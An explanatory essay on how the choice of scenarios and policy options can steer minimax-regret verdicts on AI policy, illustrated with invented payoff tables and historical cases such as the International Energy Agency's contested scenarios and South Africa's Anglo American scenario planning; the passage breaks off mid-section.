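# How advocates' choice of scenarios and options can steer minimax-regret verdicts on AI policy

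## What is minimax regret, and why use it on AI policy?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a policy without assigning probabilities to possible futures. An analyst lists the futures and the available policies, then scores every policy in every future. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score of any listed policy in that future. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It dates from 1951 and is now fairly widely used in environmental and climate work. It is attractive for policy on artificial intelligence (AI) because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced systems will be, and governments must decide anyway. Its weakness is that the result depends on which futures and policies the analyst chooses to list.

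### How the rule works

A *scenario* describes one way the future could go, which is assumed to be outside the decision-maker's control. The *scenario set* is all the scenarios an analysis includes, and the *option menu* is all the policies it compares. A *payoff table* has a row for each option and a column for each scenario, and each cell gives the value of that option in that scenario.

In an invented example, a government must choose between two policies for the most capable AI systems, Build fast and Restrict. AI will prove either benign or hazardous, and the government cannot find out which before it chooses. Build fast scores 100 if AI proves benign and 0 if it proves hazardous. Restrict scores 40 if AI proves benign and 50 if it proves hazardous.

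*Regret* is a technical term for the gap, in a given scenario, between an option's payoff and that of the best available option. If AI proves benign, Build fast is the best option, so it has a regret of 0 and Restrict has a regret of 60. If AI proves hazardous, Restrict is best, and Build fast has a regret of 50.

| Option | Payoff if benign | Payoff if hazardous | Regret if benign | Regret if hazardous | Largest regret |
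|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Restrict | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The last step is to compare the largest regrets, 50 and 60, and choose the option with the smaller one. The *verdict*, the option the rule selects for a given scenario set and option menu, is Build fast.

In symbols, write u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in scenario s. The regret of a in s is

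R(a, s) = [the largest u(b, s) over all options b on the menu] − u(a, s).

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret R(a, s) across all scenarios is smallest, which is why it is called "minimax", the minimum of a maximum. The scenario set determines where the largest regret can occur, and the menu of options supplies the benchmark for every option, so adding one entry to either can reverse the verdict. Reversals caused by a third option are very common under this rule, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022).

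The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied *maximin*, a rule that ranks options by their worst payoff alone. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recount that Savage found maximin too pessimistic and wanted another way to pick an action that works tolerably well in every scenario. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, though they agree only in special cases. They disagree in the invented table, where maximin favors Restrict because its worst payoff is 40, while that of Build fast is 0. The difference matters for AI policy because maximin has supporters there too. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recommends it for AI regulation on the ground that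 the technology's path is uncertain and could include catastrophe.

An analyst willing to use probabilities would need neither rule. On these payoffs, Build fast has the higher expected value if the chance of benign AI is above 5 in 11, about 45 percent. Expected value therefore favors building fast for someone who puts that chance at 60 percent and restricting for someone who puts it at 30 percent, while minimax regret gives both people the same answer.

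The rule still has hidden weights. With two options and two scenarios, and neither option better in both, minimax regret always picks the option with the higher average payoff (here 50 against 45), as if the scenarios were equally likely. In larger tables the two methods can disagree. Doss-Gollin (2026), in a set of lecture notes titled *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, compares three dike heights under three levels of sea-level rise. Minimax regret picks the medium dike, while equal weights pick the high one. Doss-Gollin still considers the claim that such methods avoid probabilities incomplete at best, because the choice of scenarios introduces unstated assumptions about likelihood.

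### Why analysts use it: the climate case

People usually use minimax regret under *deep uncertainty*, when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) cites a reference work that describes people who can list several plausible alternatives but cannot rank them by likelihood. An expected-value calculation then needs probabilities that nobody can defend to the others.

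DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, addressed two disputes of this kind at once. Climate scientists have several credible models and no accepted way of weighting them. Economists disagree about the discount rate, the annual rate at which an analysis shrinks future costs and benefits, partly because they disagree about the ethical question of how much the welfare of later generations should count. The paper combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, to get 42 scenarios. Its 43 options were the best path of emissions cuts for each scenario, plus doing nothing. Regret was the extra cost, in emissions cuts and climate damage together, of having planned for the wrong model or rate.

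The rule selected a path built on a 2 percent discount rate under all nine combinations of cost and damage assumptions tested. In seven of the nine, peak warming stayed below 2°C. The size of the possible mistakes helps explain why such a low rate won. In one illustration, doing nothing costs 0.79 percent of discounted future world output at a 5 percent rate, compared with 0.51 percent for the best path. At a 1 percent rate, doing nothing costs 42 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for the best path. Because the rule counts only the largest regrets, the low-rate scenarios largely determine the result. Every option except inaction was the best path for some listed rate, so a list starting at 3 percent could not have produced a 2 percent answer.

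DeCanio and colleagues also defend the rule as a way of building consensus. If people disagree about which scenario is true, minimax regret limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best option under anyone's scenario. This is a good argument, but only for people whose view is included in the scenario set.

### Regret analysis in AI policy

AI policy looks like a natural next use for minimax regret. The public argument has two poles much like the two rows of the invented table. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, describes them as "permissionless innovation" and a precautionary approach that would restrict frontier models until their developers can show that they are safe. The disagreements between them include some that data cannot yet settle. One is how productive safety research is. Proposals to pace AI development depend on the answer, but the economist Li Gan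 observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured it in terms of danger averted. A short delay provides a lot of protection if safety research is productive, but keeping danger under the same limit could take years of delay if it is weak, and a regulator has to write the rules before knowing which is true. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that waiting for accurate forecasts leads to either gridlock over assumptions or overconfidence, and recommends testing strategies against hundreds of plausible futures instead.

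The fit is imperfect because the rule doesn't need probabilities but still needs payoffs. Suppose the analyst in the invented case had scored Build fast in the hazardous scenario at −20 instead of 0. Its largest regret would be 70, and the verdict would be Restrict. The switching value, the value of a disputed number at which the verdict changes, is −10. People who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone will not easily agree on whether the score should be above or below −10.

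One published study applies minimax regret to a narrow question in AI policy. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a regulator must fix how a single lab divides its computing power among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and service to customers. The scenarios are 13 accounts of how safety research might work, which differ, for instance, in how productive it is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether it also speeds up capability research. The options are a grid of 11,804 fixed splits. In every scenario, the chosen split must respect a cap on the services customers lose and a 12-month limit on delay. Payoffs are probabilities of catastrophe, so a split's regret is how many percentage points riskier it is than the best split for a regulator who knew the true scenario.

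In the lead case, the rule allocates 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. The largest regret, 5.9 points, comes from a scenario in which safety work also advances capability. In the ten scenarios without that side effect, the regret is zero to two decimal places. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and do not estimate the real danger.

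A split can have low regret and still leave catastrophe likely. In one scenario, the selected split leaves a 99.25 percent probability of catastrophe but has zero regret, because no allowed split does better. Gan also cautions that differences in probability shrink near certainty, so a different measure of danger could rank the splits differently.

No published study appears to have applied minimax regret to the larger choice between building fast and restricting. Root (2026) uses a related method in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organization RAND. He assigns payoffs to players in a race toward human-level AI, but then uses game theory to analyze how rivals would act. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, says its writer had not yet seen anyone in AI governance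 use computers to explore thousands of futures. Supporters and opponents of a *slowdown*, meaning any policy intended to make frontier AI capabilities advance more slowly, have published lists of futures and plans that an analyst could turn into a payoff table, but they have not calculated regrets from them.

### Strategic framing

Decision theory offers little help with drawing up the lists of scenarios and options. Dominitz and Manski point out that abstract decision theory treats the set of possible states as entirely subjective, although the chosen action "can vary markedly" with that set when everything else stays fixed. Doss-Gollin summarizes a warning from the climate-policy researchers Lempert and Schlesinger that whoever controls the probability assumptions controls the policy conclusion. Minimax regret removes the explicit probabilities, but someone still controls the lists. That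 control is harder to notice, because a missing scenario or option leaves no number for a critic to dispute.

*Strategic framing* means choosing which scenarios and options to list in order to influence the verdict. For example, removing a scenario can change the options' maximum regrets, and so which option has the lowest one. Strategic framing differs from persuasive wording, such as renaming Restrict "Protect", which might sway a reader but doesn't change any regret in the table.

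Every list of scenarios or options leaves something out, which does not necessarily make it biased. A longer list is not always better, because, according to Dominitz and Manski, too small a set of states assumes knowledge that the analyst lacks, while too large a set discards credible information. Honest analysts will choose different sets. The options also depend on the question being studied. Gan's grid contains no complete halt to capability research, because every split gives that research at least 2 percent of computing power, and the limit on delay would exclude a long halt anyway. Gan states both restrictions openly, and nothing in the paper suggests an intent to steer the answer. Still, a supporter of an indefinite halt would find that option missing from the calculation.

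Anyone with the payoff table can check whether leaving out a scenario or option affects the verdict by adding it, scoring it, and recalculating. The new scores may be disputed, but if the verdict changes under scores that both sides accept, the omission mattered, whatever the analyst intended. Showing intent requires separate evidence, such as a client's instructions, or an early draft that included the entry and a message explaining why it had to be removed. A lopsided list alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because people who sincerely favor a policy tend to think first of the futures in which it does well.

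## How can one added or omitted entry reverse the verdict?

A larger version of the invented example shows the effect. The government can now also choose a Global halt, which stops frontier development everywhere, or an All-out race, which gives up most safety checks for speed. The example also adds a third scenario, "rival overtakes", in which a foreign competitor makes a strong bid for the lead whatever the government decides. All twelve payoffs are invented and do not estimate the effects of real policies.

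| Option | Benign | Hazardous | Rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Restrict | 40 | 50 | −5 |
| Global halt | 10 | 80 | −20 |
| All-out race | 130 | −30 | 70 |

This kind of payoff table leaves out the possibility that restricting AI at home might make a rival's success more likely. Edward Anderson and Stan Zachary make the same simplification in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, but they warn that some decisions make the futures that favor them more likely.

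### Adding an option

This example leaves out the rival scenario. If Build fast and Restrict are the only options, their largest regrets are 50 and 60, so Build fast wins. Adding Global halt raises the best available payoff in the hazardous scenario from 50 to 80. Build fast has a payoff of 0 there, so its largest regret rises to 80. Restrict now has a regret of 30 there, but its largest regret is still 60, in the benign scenario. Global halt has a largest regret of 90 because its payoff in the benign scenario is so low. Restrict therefore wins, even though nobody picks Global halt and the payoffs of Build fast and Restrict have not changed.

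Adding All-out race as well reverses the verdict again. It raises the best benign payoff from 100 to 130, which increases Restrict's largest regret to 90 and leaves Build fast's at 80.

| Options listed | Build fast | Restrict | Global halt | All-out race | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast, Restrict | 50 | 60 | | | Build fast |
| The same plus Global halt | 80 | 60 | 90 | | Restrict |
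| All four | 80 | 90 | 120 | 110 | Build fast |

*Menu dependence* means that the ranking of two options changes when a third is added or removed. A *decoy option* is one that is not chosen but changes which other option is chosen. Global halt is a decoy on the three-option menu, and All-out race is one on the four-option menu. The arithmetic alone is enough to change the choice, whether or not the decoy also affects the chooser's psychology.

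With these two scenarios, Build fast ranks above Restrict if the best benign payoff on the menu exceeds the best hazardous payoff by more than 40. The difference is 50 on the original menu, 20 when Global halt is added, and 50 again when All-out race is added too. The two extra options affect this ranking only by changing the best payoffs, so how badly they do in their bad scenarios is irrelevant.

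On the three-option menu, the switching value for Global halt is therefore 60 in the hazardous scenario. If it pays more than that, Restrict overtakes Build fast. If it pays more than 140, Global halt itself wins, so it acts as a decoy between 60 and 140. All-out race in turn must pay more than 120 in the benign scenario to put Build fast back in front. A supporter of Restrict could then argue that Global halt is really worth 95 in the hazardous scenario, not 80, and Restrict would win again, with a maximum regret of 90 against 95 for Build fast. Only evidence about the payoffs can stop this bidding, since the rule itself sets no limit on it. The two sides may therefore end up arguing over how well a policy would work when neither intends to adopt it.

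A decoy can be a more extreme version of the option it helps. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a robot that has dropped a delivery of 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten of them. Continuing the delivery yields 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new ones yields 0 either way. Checking the box first yields 5,001 or −4,999. Checking wins because its largest regret is 4,999, against 10,000 for each of the others. Halpern and Leung then add an option that doubles both the gain and the loss from continuing. This raises the largest regret from checking to 14,999 but leaves it at 10,000 for continuing, so the robot should now continue without checking. The added option has a largest regret of 20,000 and does not win. All-out race helps Build fast in much the same way.

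Policies often come in packages, and considering a measure that nobody adopts can remove a component from the chosen package. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs add up. The rule selects X and Y if Z is unavailable, but Y alone if Z is available. In one scenario, Y and Z together would save 4 units, while the most that can be saved without Z is 2. X and Y together save only 1 there, so making Z available raises their regret from 1 to 3. The largest regret of Y alone remains 2.

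The list of options can also grow during an analysis. Analysts use Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND around the turn of the millennium, to look for policies with small regret across many simulated futures. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that its developers encourage participants to propose new strategies as they go. This is a sensible way to find better policies, but a proposal that does very well in a few futures also raises the benchmark for every existing strategy in those futures.

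### Adding a scenario

With all four options and all three scenarios, the regrets are as follows.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if hazardous | Regret if rival overtakes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 30 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Restrict | 90 | 30 | 75 | 90 |
| Global halt | 120 | 0 | 90 | 120 |
| All-out race | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

Build fast wins because the list includes the benign scenario, which raises Restrict's largest regret from 75 to 90. If the analyst had listed only the hazardous and rival scenarios, perhaps because a benign outcome seemed to need no policy, Restrict would have won, with a largest regret of 75 against 80 for Build fast.

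Omitting the rival scenario, by contrast, doesn't change the verdict, because no option in this table has its largest regret there. The scenarios people argue about most don't necessarily determine the result. A supporter of building fast might campaign hard to include the rival scenario and gain nothing, as long as the benign scenario is already on the list.

Adding a scenario can raise an option's largest regret but never lower it. To displace the leading option, an advocate therefore needs a scenario in which that option falls far enough short of the best one while some competitor does not. They can always invent such a scenario, and the only obstacle is persuading others to take it seriously.

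The sea-level example in Doss-Gollin's lecture notes is even more sensitive, because any of the three dikes can win depending on which of the three scenarios are included. The medium dike wins when all three are included. Without the scenario of high sea-level rise, the low dike wins with a largest regret of 2, compared with 6 for the medium dike and 11 for the high one. Without the scenario of low sea-level rise, the high dike wins with a largest regret of 1.

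A long list of scenarios does not protect against this, particularly when the policy is set on a continuous scale instead of chosen from a short menu. Anderson and Zachary prove that, for a policy described by n numbers, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. The proof requires, roughly, that regret in each scenario keeps rising as the policy moves away from the best policy for that scenario. If the policy is a single number, such as the length of a delay, two scenarios can determine it even if the analyst has listed fifty. They conclude that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

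### The general result

The reversals above do not depend on carefully chosen numbers. If each of two options beats the other in at least one scenario, someone can put either one ahead by inventing a third option.

If option a has a higher payoff than option b in scenario s, an advocate can rank a above b by adding a third option. This option has a very large payoff in s and, in every other scenario, a payoff no higher than the best already available. It raises the benchmark in s, so the regrets of a and b in s rise by the same amount, while their regrets in other scenarios do not change. If the added payoff is large enough, a and b both have their largest regret in s, and a ranks higher because its regret there is smaller. An advocate can instead put b ahead by giving the added option its very large payoff in a scenario where b does better. The added option need not win, because a disastrous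 payoff in some other scenario will give it a larger maximum regret than the option it is meant to help.

Anderson and Zachary prove the stronger result that an option can be made the overall winner if it is the single best in some scenario. Global halt comes last of the four options in the full table, but it is the best if AI proves hazardous. Adding a fifth option worth 175 in that scenario and 0 in the other two would make Global halt the verdict. Its largest regret would still be 120, while Restrict's would rise to 125 and Build fast's to 175, and the fifth option's would be 130.

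The result assumes that people believe the invented payoffs. A payoff of 175 is more than twice what any listed policy achieves in the hazardous scenario, so a critic would rightly ask what such a policy could be. Global halt, with a payoff of 80, needed to exceed the threshold of 60 by only a modest amount. The risk of manipulation is greatest when the existing options have similar largest regrets, because a small, believable exaggeration is then enough to reverse the verdict.

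Changing the formula offers little protection. Anderson and Zachary consider every rule that combines an option's regrets into one continuous score that never improves when a regret grows. If there are at least three options, the only such rules that avoid menu dependence are equivalent to minimizing expected cost with some set of probabilities. Measuring each option against the median option instead of the best is harder to manipulate, because a single extravagant entry has less influence, but adding several ordinary options can still move the median.

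Even when a decision-maker has partial information about probabilities, removing one option can change how the others rank. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player, Ida, believes that the probability of an opponent's move lies between 0.25 and 1. She applies a version of minimax regret that uses this range. With four actions available, she is indifferent between three of them, u, m and c. When u is removed, she prefers c to m.

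### What cannot change the ranking

Adding an option does not change the regrets of the others if, in every scenario, some option already on the menu does at least as well. This condition covers dominated options, which a single competitor matches or beats in every scenario, and options that different competitors match or beat in different scenarios. Halpern and Leung include independence from such never strictly best options among the axioms that characterize their version of minimax regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats menu dependence as well known and requires only this weaker kind of independence.

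An option of this kind can still win. Suppose a compromise policy has payoffs of 70, 20 and 30 in the three scenarios. It is not the best option in any of them, so adding it leaves the other four options' largest regrets at 80, 90, 120 and 110. Its own largest regret is 60, so minimax regret selects it. Omitting moderate policies is therefore another way to influence the result, and it probably attracts less notice than adding an extreme policy, since nobody has to defend an unlikely payoff.

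Listing the same scenario twice does not change a minimax-regret verdict, because a maximum does not depend on how often a number appears. It can, however, reverse a ranking by average payoff. If an advocate lists the hazardous scenario twice under different names and still weights the entries equally, the average payoff of Build fast falls from 50 to about 33, while that of Restrict rises from 45 to about 47. The minimax-regret verdict can change too if the two versions have slightly different payoffs.

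A scenario in which every option does equally well or badly doesn't affect the verdict, because every regret in it is zero. Adding a catastrophe that no policy could prevent therefore makes the list more alarming without changing the verdict. If the options differ slightly in a scenario, the resulting regrets matter only if they exceed an option's largest regret elsewhere.

### How other rules compare

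Maximin is not menu dependent, because an option's worst payoff doesn't depend on the other options. With only the benign and hazardous scenarios, it selects Restrict whether or not Global halt and All-out race are on the menu. However, it is sensitive to the choice of scenarios. Adding the rival scenario lowers Restrict's worst payoff from 40 to −5, so maximin selects Build fast, whose worst payoff is still 0. This might surprise an advocate of caution who prefers maximin. With all four options on the menu, adding the same scenario did not change the minimax-regret verdict.

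Maximin can also let an almost irrelevant difference decide the verdict. If some disaster would cost 200 under one policy and 199 under another, and nothing else on the list were as bad, maximin would choose the policy that costs 199, however much better the other one did in every other scenario. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random costs between 0 and 1, with three options and two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.3286 for minimax regret and 0.3429 for the cost version of maximin. The advantage is modest and the test is artificial, but the result suggests that maximin's independence from the menu comes with worse average performance.

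Ranking options by expected value with fixed probabilities also avoids menu dependence. If the chance of benign AI is 60 percent and the chance of hazardous AI is 40 percent, Build fast has an expected value of 60 and Restrict 44. Adding All-out race puts a new option on top, at 66, but Build fast still ranks above Restrict by the same margin. A new scenario can change the ranking because it takes probability from the others, but the analyst has to state how much.

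### Chernoff's objection and the replies

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff argued that menu dependence counts against minimax regret as a rule for rational choice. His objection rests on the principle that an option chosen from a long menu should also be chosen from any shorter menu that still includes it. The problem set *Decisions Under Ignorance* calls this Chernoff's condition or Sen's α. Minimax regret violates it in the invented example. The rule picks Restrict from the menu of three, but picks Build fast once Global halt, which nobody wanted, is removed.

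In *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) illustrated the absurdity of such a reversal with a customer who prefers duck to chicken or ham only because the butcher also has geese. He accepted this criticism of minimax regret, although the rule was his own. He wrote that it would be absurd to claim that the rule selects the best available act, but that he knew of nobody who made that claim. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for people who cannot work out what is best, because they reject subjective probabilities or because their own are too vague to use.

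Given Savage's concession, an analyst can truthfully report that Restrict has the smallest maximum regret among three listed policies, but not that minimax regret has shown Restrict to be better than Build fast. The rule ranks those two policies only relative to a particular list of options.

The rule can produce a cycle when it compares options two at a time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that x has payoffs of 0, 1 and 3 in three scenarios, y has 1, 3 and 0, and z has 3, 0 and 1. If only x and y are available, x wins, with a largest regret of 2 against 3. By the same margin, y beats z and z beats x. If a committee used the rule to eliminate one option at each vote, the winner would depend on the order of the votes.

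Avoiding menu dependence also has a drawback. Savage observes that a rule without it must produce a single ranking of all acts. If this ranking also respects his "sure-thing principle", which implies that scenarios in which two acts have the same result should not affect the choice between them, it practically defines a set of probabilities. Maximin avoids both menu dependence and probabilities, but it violates the principle. If the analyst added a scenario in which both Build fast and Restrict scored −100, maximin would rate them equal, even though it preferred Restrict before. People without probabilities must therefore accept either menu dependence or violations of the sure-thing principle. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, lists Chernoff's objection among the arguments against minimax regret but still favors the rule, partly because it keeps the decision uniformly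 close to the best one. He thinks there are reasonable ways to choose among undominated decision rules, but no optimal way.

A more direct reply is that a real forgone opportunity should count. If a global halt is achievable and AI proves hazardous, a government that builds fast loses 80 rather than 50 compared with what it could have had. Savage gives an example in which such a change of mind seems natural. A banquet committee is about to agree on chicken when it learns that goose is available, and it compromises on duck. Some members now have a better alternative, so settling for chicken would disappoint them more. Similarly, people who expect hazardous AI have a stronger complaint against Build fast if a halt was really possible.

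It is less clear what should happen when an opportunity is lost. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) separate the options that set the benchmark from those that can still be chosen. In their example, a student has an exam in two days and does not know whether it will be hard. Under minimax regret, she should play on the first day and study on the second. If on the second day she compares only the two remaining choices, she should play again under the same rule, and she never studies. If studying on both days stays in the benchmark, although it is no longer available, she should keep to the plan. Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals cannot occur if the benchmark menu stays fixed and no new information arrives. With new information, a fixed benchmark is still necessary to rule them out but is no longer sufficient.

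Others think that a rational person should ignore opportunities that are gone. Suppose that, in the invented example, a global halt was once possible but rivals have since refused to take part. Removing the halt from the benchmark changes the verdict on the two-scenario table from Restrict to Build fast. Keeping it there is more consistent over time, but it means choosing a policy by comparison with something that no government can now do. If the refusal also reveals something about how the rivals will behave later, the analyst should revise the payoffs of the remaining options too, and a change in the verdict for that reason would not be menu dependence.

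The reply from forgone opportunities does not justify including an option that was never possible. If rivals would always have refused a halt, the 80 in the table was never available, and the regret measured against it is not a real loss. Whether Global halt belongs in the benchmark therefore depends partly on what governments could in fact have agreed to. A payoff table does not show this, because it lists payoffs for achievable and impossible policies in the same way.

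## How have scenario sets been used to steer policy before?

Energy agencies, companies and climate researchers have published influential scenario sets for decades, and critics have often accused them of choosing scenarios to suit a policy. Three of these disputes are especially well documented. None of the planners involved used minimax regret, so the cases mainly show who controls a scenario set and what can happen when it changes. The effect of such a change on a regret calculation has to be worked out separately, often with simple arithmetic.

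### The International Energy Agency's missing baseline

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Governments, energy companies and investors use its annual *World Energy Outlook* for planning. Each edition compares several scenarios that share assumptions about population and economic growth but differ on policy and technology. IEA staff build the scenarios, and a board of officials from the member countries' energy ministries approves the agency's budget and program of work.

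Until 2019 the list regularly included a Current Policies Scenario, which counts only measures already written into law or regulation. The 2020 edition dropped it, leaving the Stated Policies Scenario as the closest thing to a baseline. That scenario also counts policies that governments have developed but not yet enacted. By 2024 the list had two other scenarios, one in which countries meet all their climate pledges on time and one in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050. Oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three.

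| Edition | Main scenarios | Oil demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Stated Policies, Announced Pledges, Net Zero | Peaks before 2030 in all three |
| 2025 | Current Policies, Stated Policies, Net Zero, universal energy access | Reaches 113 million barrels a day in 2050 under Current Policies; flattens around 2030 under Stated Policies |
| 2026 | Current Policies, Stated Policies, Net Zero, plus an Additional Response Case | Falls to 85 million barrels a day in 2050 in the new case |

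The agency has given two explanations for the 2020 decision. At the time, it said it was "difficult to imagine" such a pathway prevailing in the circumstances, according to Evans and Nam's *IEA* (2025), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. In *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), it cited turmoil in energy markets and rapid policy changes during the pandemic. The explanations are compatible, but the first is a judgment about likelihood that in effect gave the pathway a probability of zero.

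In *Restoring the International Energy Agency's Energy Security Mission* (2024), Republican staff of the US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources complained that the agency had replaced a business-as-usual baseline with a hypothetical one that was "tailor-made" to discourage investment in oil and gas. They also claimed that the agency's projections had directly affected policy. They wrote that when the Biden administration paused new permits for liquefied natural gas exports in early 2024, it relied on the IEA's projected peak in gas demand and ignored its own Energy Information Administration, which expected demand to grow until 2050. If that is right, the administration had two sets of projections and chose the one that favored a pause. This would show that the IEA's scenarios were a convenient justification for the decision, but not that they caused it.

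Mills and Atkinson (2025) made the same complaint a month later in *Energy Delusions*, written for the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank. Atkinson, a former head of the IEA's oil division, said the critique was meant to influence the incoming Trump administration, according to Reuters' *New report aims to turn IEA away from energy transition focus* (2025). Rigzone's *USA Threatens to Abandon IEA Over Green Leaning Energy Forecasts* reports that in July 2025 the new energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw from it. The threat mattered because the country had been providing 23 percent of the agency's regular budget and 14 percent of its total budget.

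The IEA brought back its Current Policies Scenario in November 2025, saying there was merit in revisiting it now that the pandemic and the global energy crisis had passed. The scenario appeared first in the detailed chapters and data tables. In *Expanding the world we know*, the part of the Outlook that describes it, oil demand rises to 113 million barrels a day by 2050. Electric vehicle sales stall outside regions with strong policy support, mainly China and Europe, and the world adds about as much solar capacity each year until 2035 as it did in 2024. Warming reaches 2.9°C by 2100, compared with about 2.5°C under Stated Policies.

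This time climate analysts objected. Evans and Nam point out that the restored scenario is far from business as usual. It requires Japan and South Korea to fail to carry out their latest electricity plans, China to abandon its provincial targets for clean power, and many governments to stop tightening efficiency standards. The energy think tank Ember called the scenario's assumptions about renewables and electric vehicles unrealistic in *Ignore the fossil noise, the electrotech revolution is happening* (2025). The IEA itself warns in its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) against reading the scenario as a forecast or as business as usual, because some technologies would spread faster than the scenario assumes if the present pace of change continued.

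Past editions give some support to this objection. ACCR (2025), an Australian shareholder group, found that total fossil fuel supply up to 2040 was 11 percent lower in the 2025 version of the scenario than in the 2015 version, and 8 percent lower than in the 2019 version. Governments kept enacting policies that the earlier versions had left out by design. But the Stated Policies Scenario has recently erred in the opposite direction. Atkinson and Sieminski (2026), in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, note that its 2025 version puts oil demand in 2050 nearly 4 million barrels a day higher than the 2024 version did. Both complaints therefore have some substance, and a list containing both scenarios describes the disagreement better than one containing only one of them.

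Atkinson and Sieminski's figures also show why advocates have reason to dispute which scenarios sit at the ends of such a list. They calculate that the world will need an additional $750 billion of oil and gas exploration over ten years if it follows the Current Policies Scenario, and an additional $300 billion if it follows Stated Policies. If we assume, for illustration, that the net-zero scenario needs no addition and that spending a dollar too much does as much harm as spending a dollar too little, minimax regret picks the midpoint between the lowest and highest needs on the list.

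| Scenarios listed | Lowest and highest need ($ billion) | Extra exploration selected ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Net Zero, Stated Policies | 0 and 300 | 150 |
| The same plus Current Policies | 0 and 750 | 375 |
| Stated Policies, Current Policies | 300 and 750 | 525 |

Restoring the Current Policies Scenario more than doubles the recommended spending, and removing the net-zero scenario would raise it by another 40 percent. When both of these extreme scenarios are included, the Stated Policies Scenario has no effect on the recommended spending, although the agency's critics have put much of their effort into disputing that scenario's realism. This is an instance of Anderson and Zachary's result for single-number policies.

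Evans and Nam attribute the scenario's return to American pressure. The timing fits, since the change came four months after Wright's ultimatum. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that Wright later praised the agency's director, Fatih Birol, for restoring the analysis and called it one of "some first steps" toward reform. The agency doesn't mention the United States in its published reasons, and an opinion column, Mining Day's *The Myth of Peak Fossil-Fuel Demand Is Crumbling*, argues that the shift away from forecasts of a peak began before Trump took office. The pressure probably affected at least the timing, but none of this evidence comes from inside the agency, and a wider list of scenarios was also defensible on its merits.

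The evidence that the scenario was removed in 2020 for political reasons is weaker. The Senate staff point out that member governments made support for net-zero emissions the agency's guiding principle, but they did so in 2022, two years after the removal. Birol had been steering the agency toward clean energy since 2015, which is consistent with the staff's account but does not prove it.

The dispute over the net-zero scenario suggests that the largest funder does not always get the scenarios it wants. In February 2026 Wright gave the agency a year to drop its support for net-zero goals, according to IENE's *US To West's Energy Watchdog* (2026). *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities* (Giordano, 2026) reports that the ministers' meeting that month removed climate change from the agency's main priorities. But European members were keen to keep the net-zero modeling,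 according to E&E News' *Trump officials scorned IEA. Now it's helping them navigate an oil crisis*. In September Wright was still threatening to pull the US out, and he asked for an agency that did not produce "scenarios that are more politically popular", as quoted in Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026).

The 2026 Outlook, published in November, kept all three contested scenarios. Evans (2026) found in *IEA*, a second Carbon Brief article, that they had changed little since the year before, despite the war with Iran and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The agency accounted for the crisis by adding an Additional Response Case, in which governments speed up electrification to reduce their dependence on imported fuel. Oil demand in this case falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035, compared with just over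 101 million under Stated Policies, according to MarineLink's *Middle East Conflict Could Cut Global Oil Demand by 4%* (2026). In two years the agency had added a new high case for oil demand and a new case between Stated Policies and net zero. The main list still omitted the pledges scenario, which the agency left out in 2025 because many countries were late in submitting new climate targets.

Even the longer list depends on judgments of likelihood. In 2025 the agency considered a future in which coal use keeps growing for decades. It conceded that this "cannot entirely be ruled out", but called it highly unlikely and did not make it a main scenario.

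### South Africa's High Road and Icarus

During the last years of apartheid, planners in South Africa used scenarios to change what political leaders thought possible. Their effect is much harder to trace than that of the IEA's scenarios, because the IEA's critics could compare its lists of scenarios from one year to the next.

Anglo American, a mining group and then South Africa's largest company, set up a scenario team in the early 1980s. Its advisers included Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, who had developed scenario planning at the oil company Shell. From 1986 Clem Sunter, an Anglo American executive, presented the results to audiences around the country, and published them the next year as *The World and South Africa in the 1990s*. He described two paths. On the "High Road", the government negotiates with the black majority, sanctions ease, power is decentralized, the state is small and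 the economy grows. On the "Low Road", the government refuses real negotiation, sanctions tighten, the state takes more control of the economy, and the country slides toward civil war.

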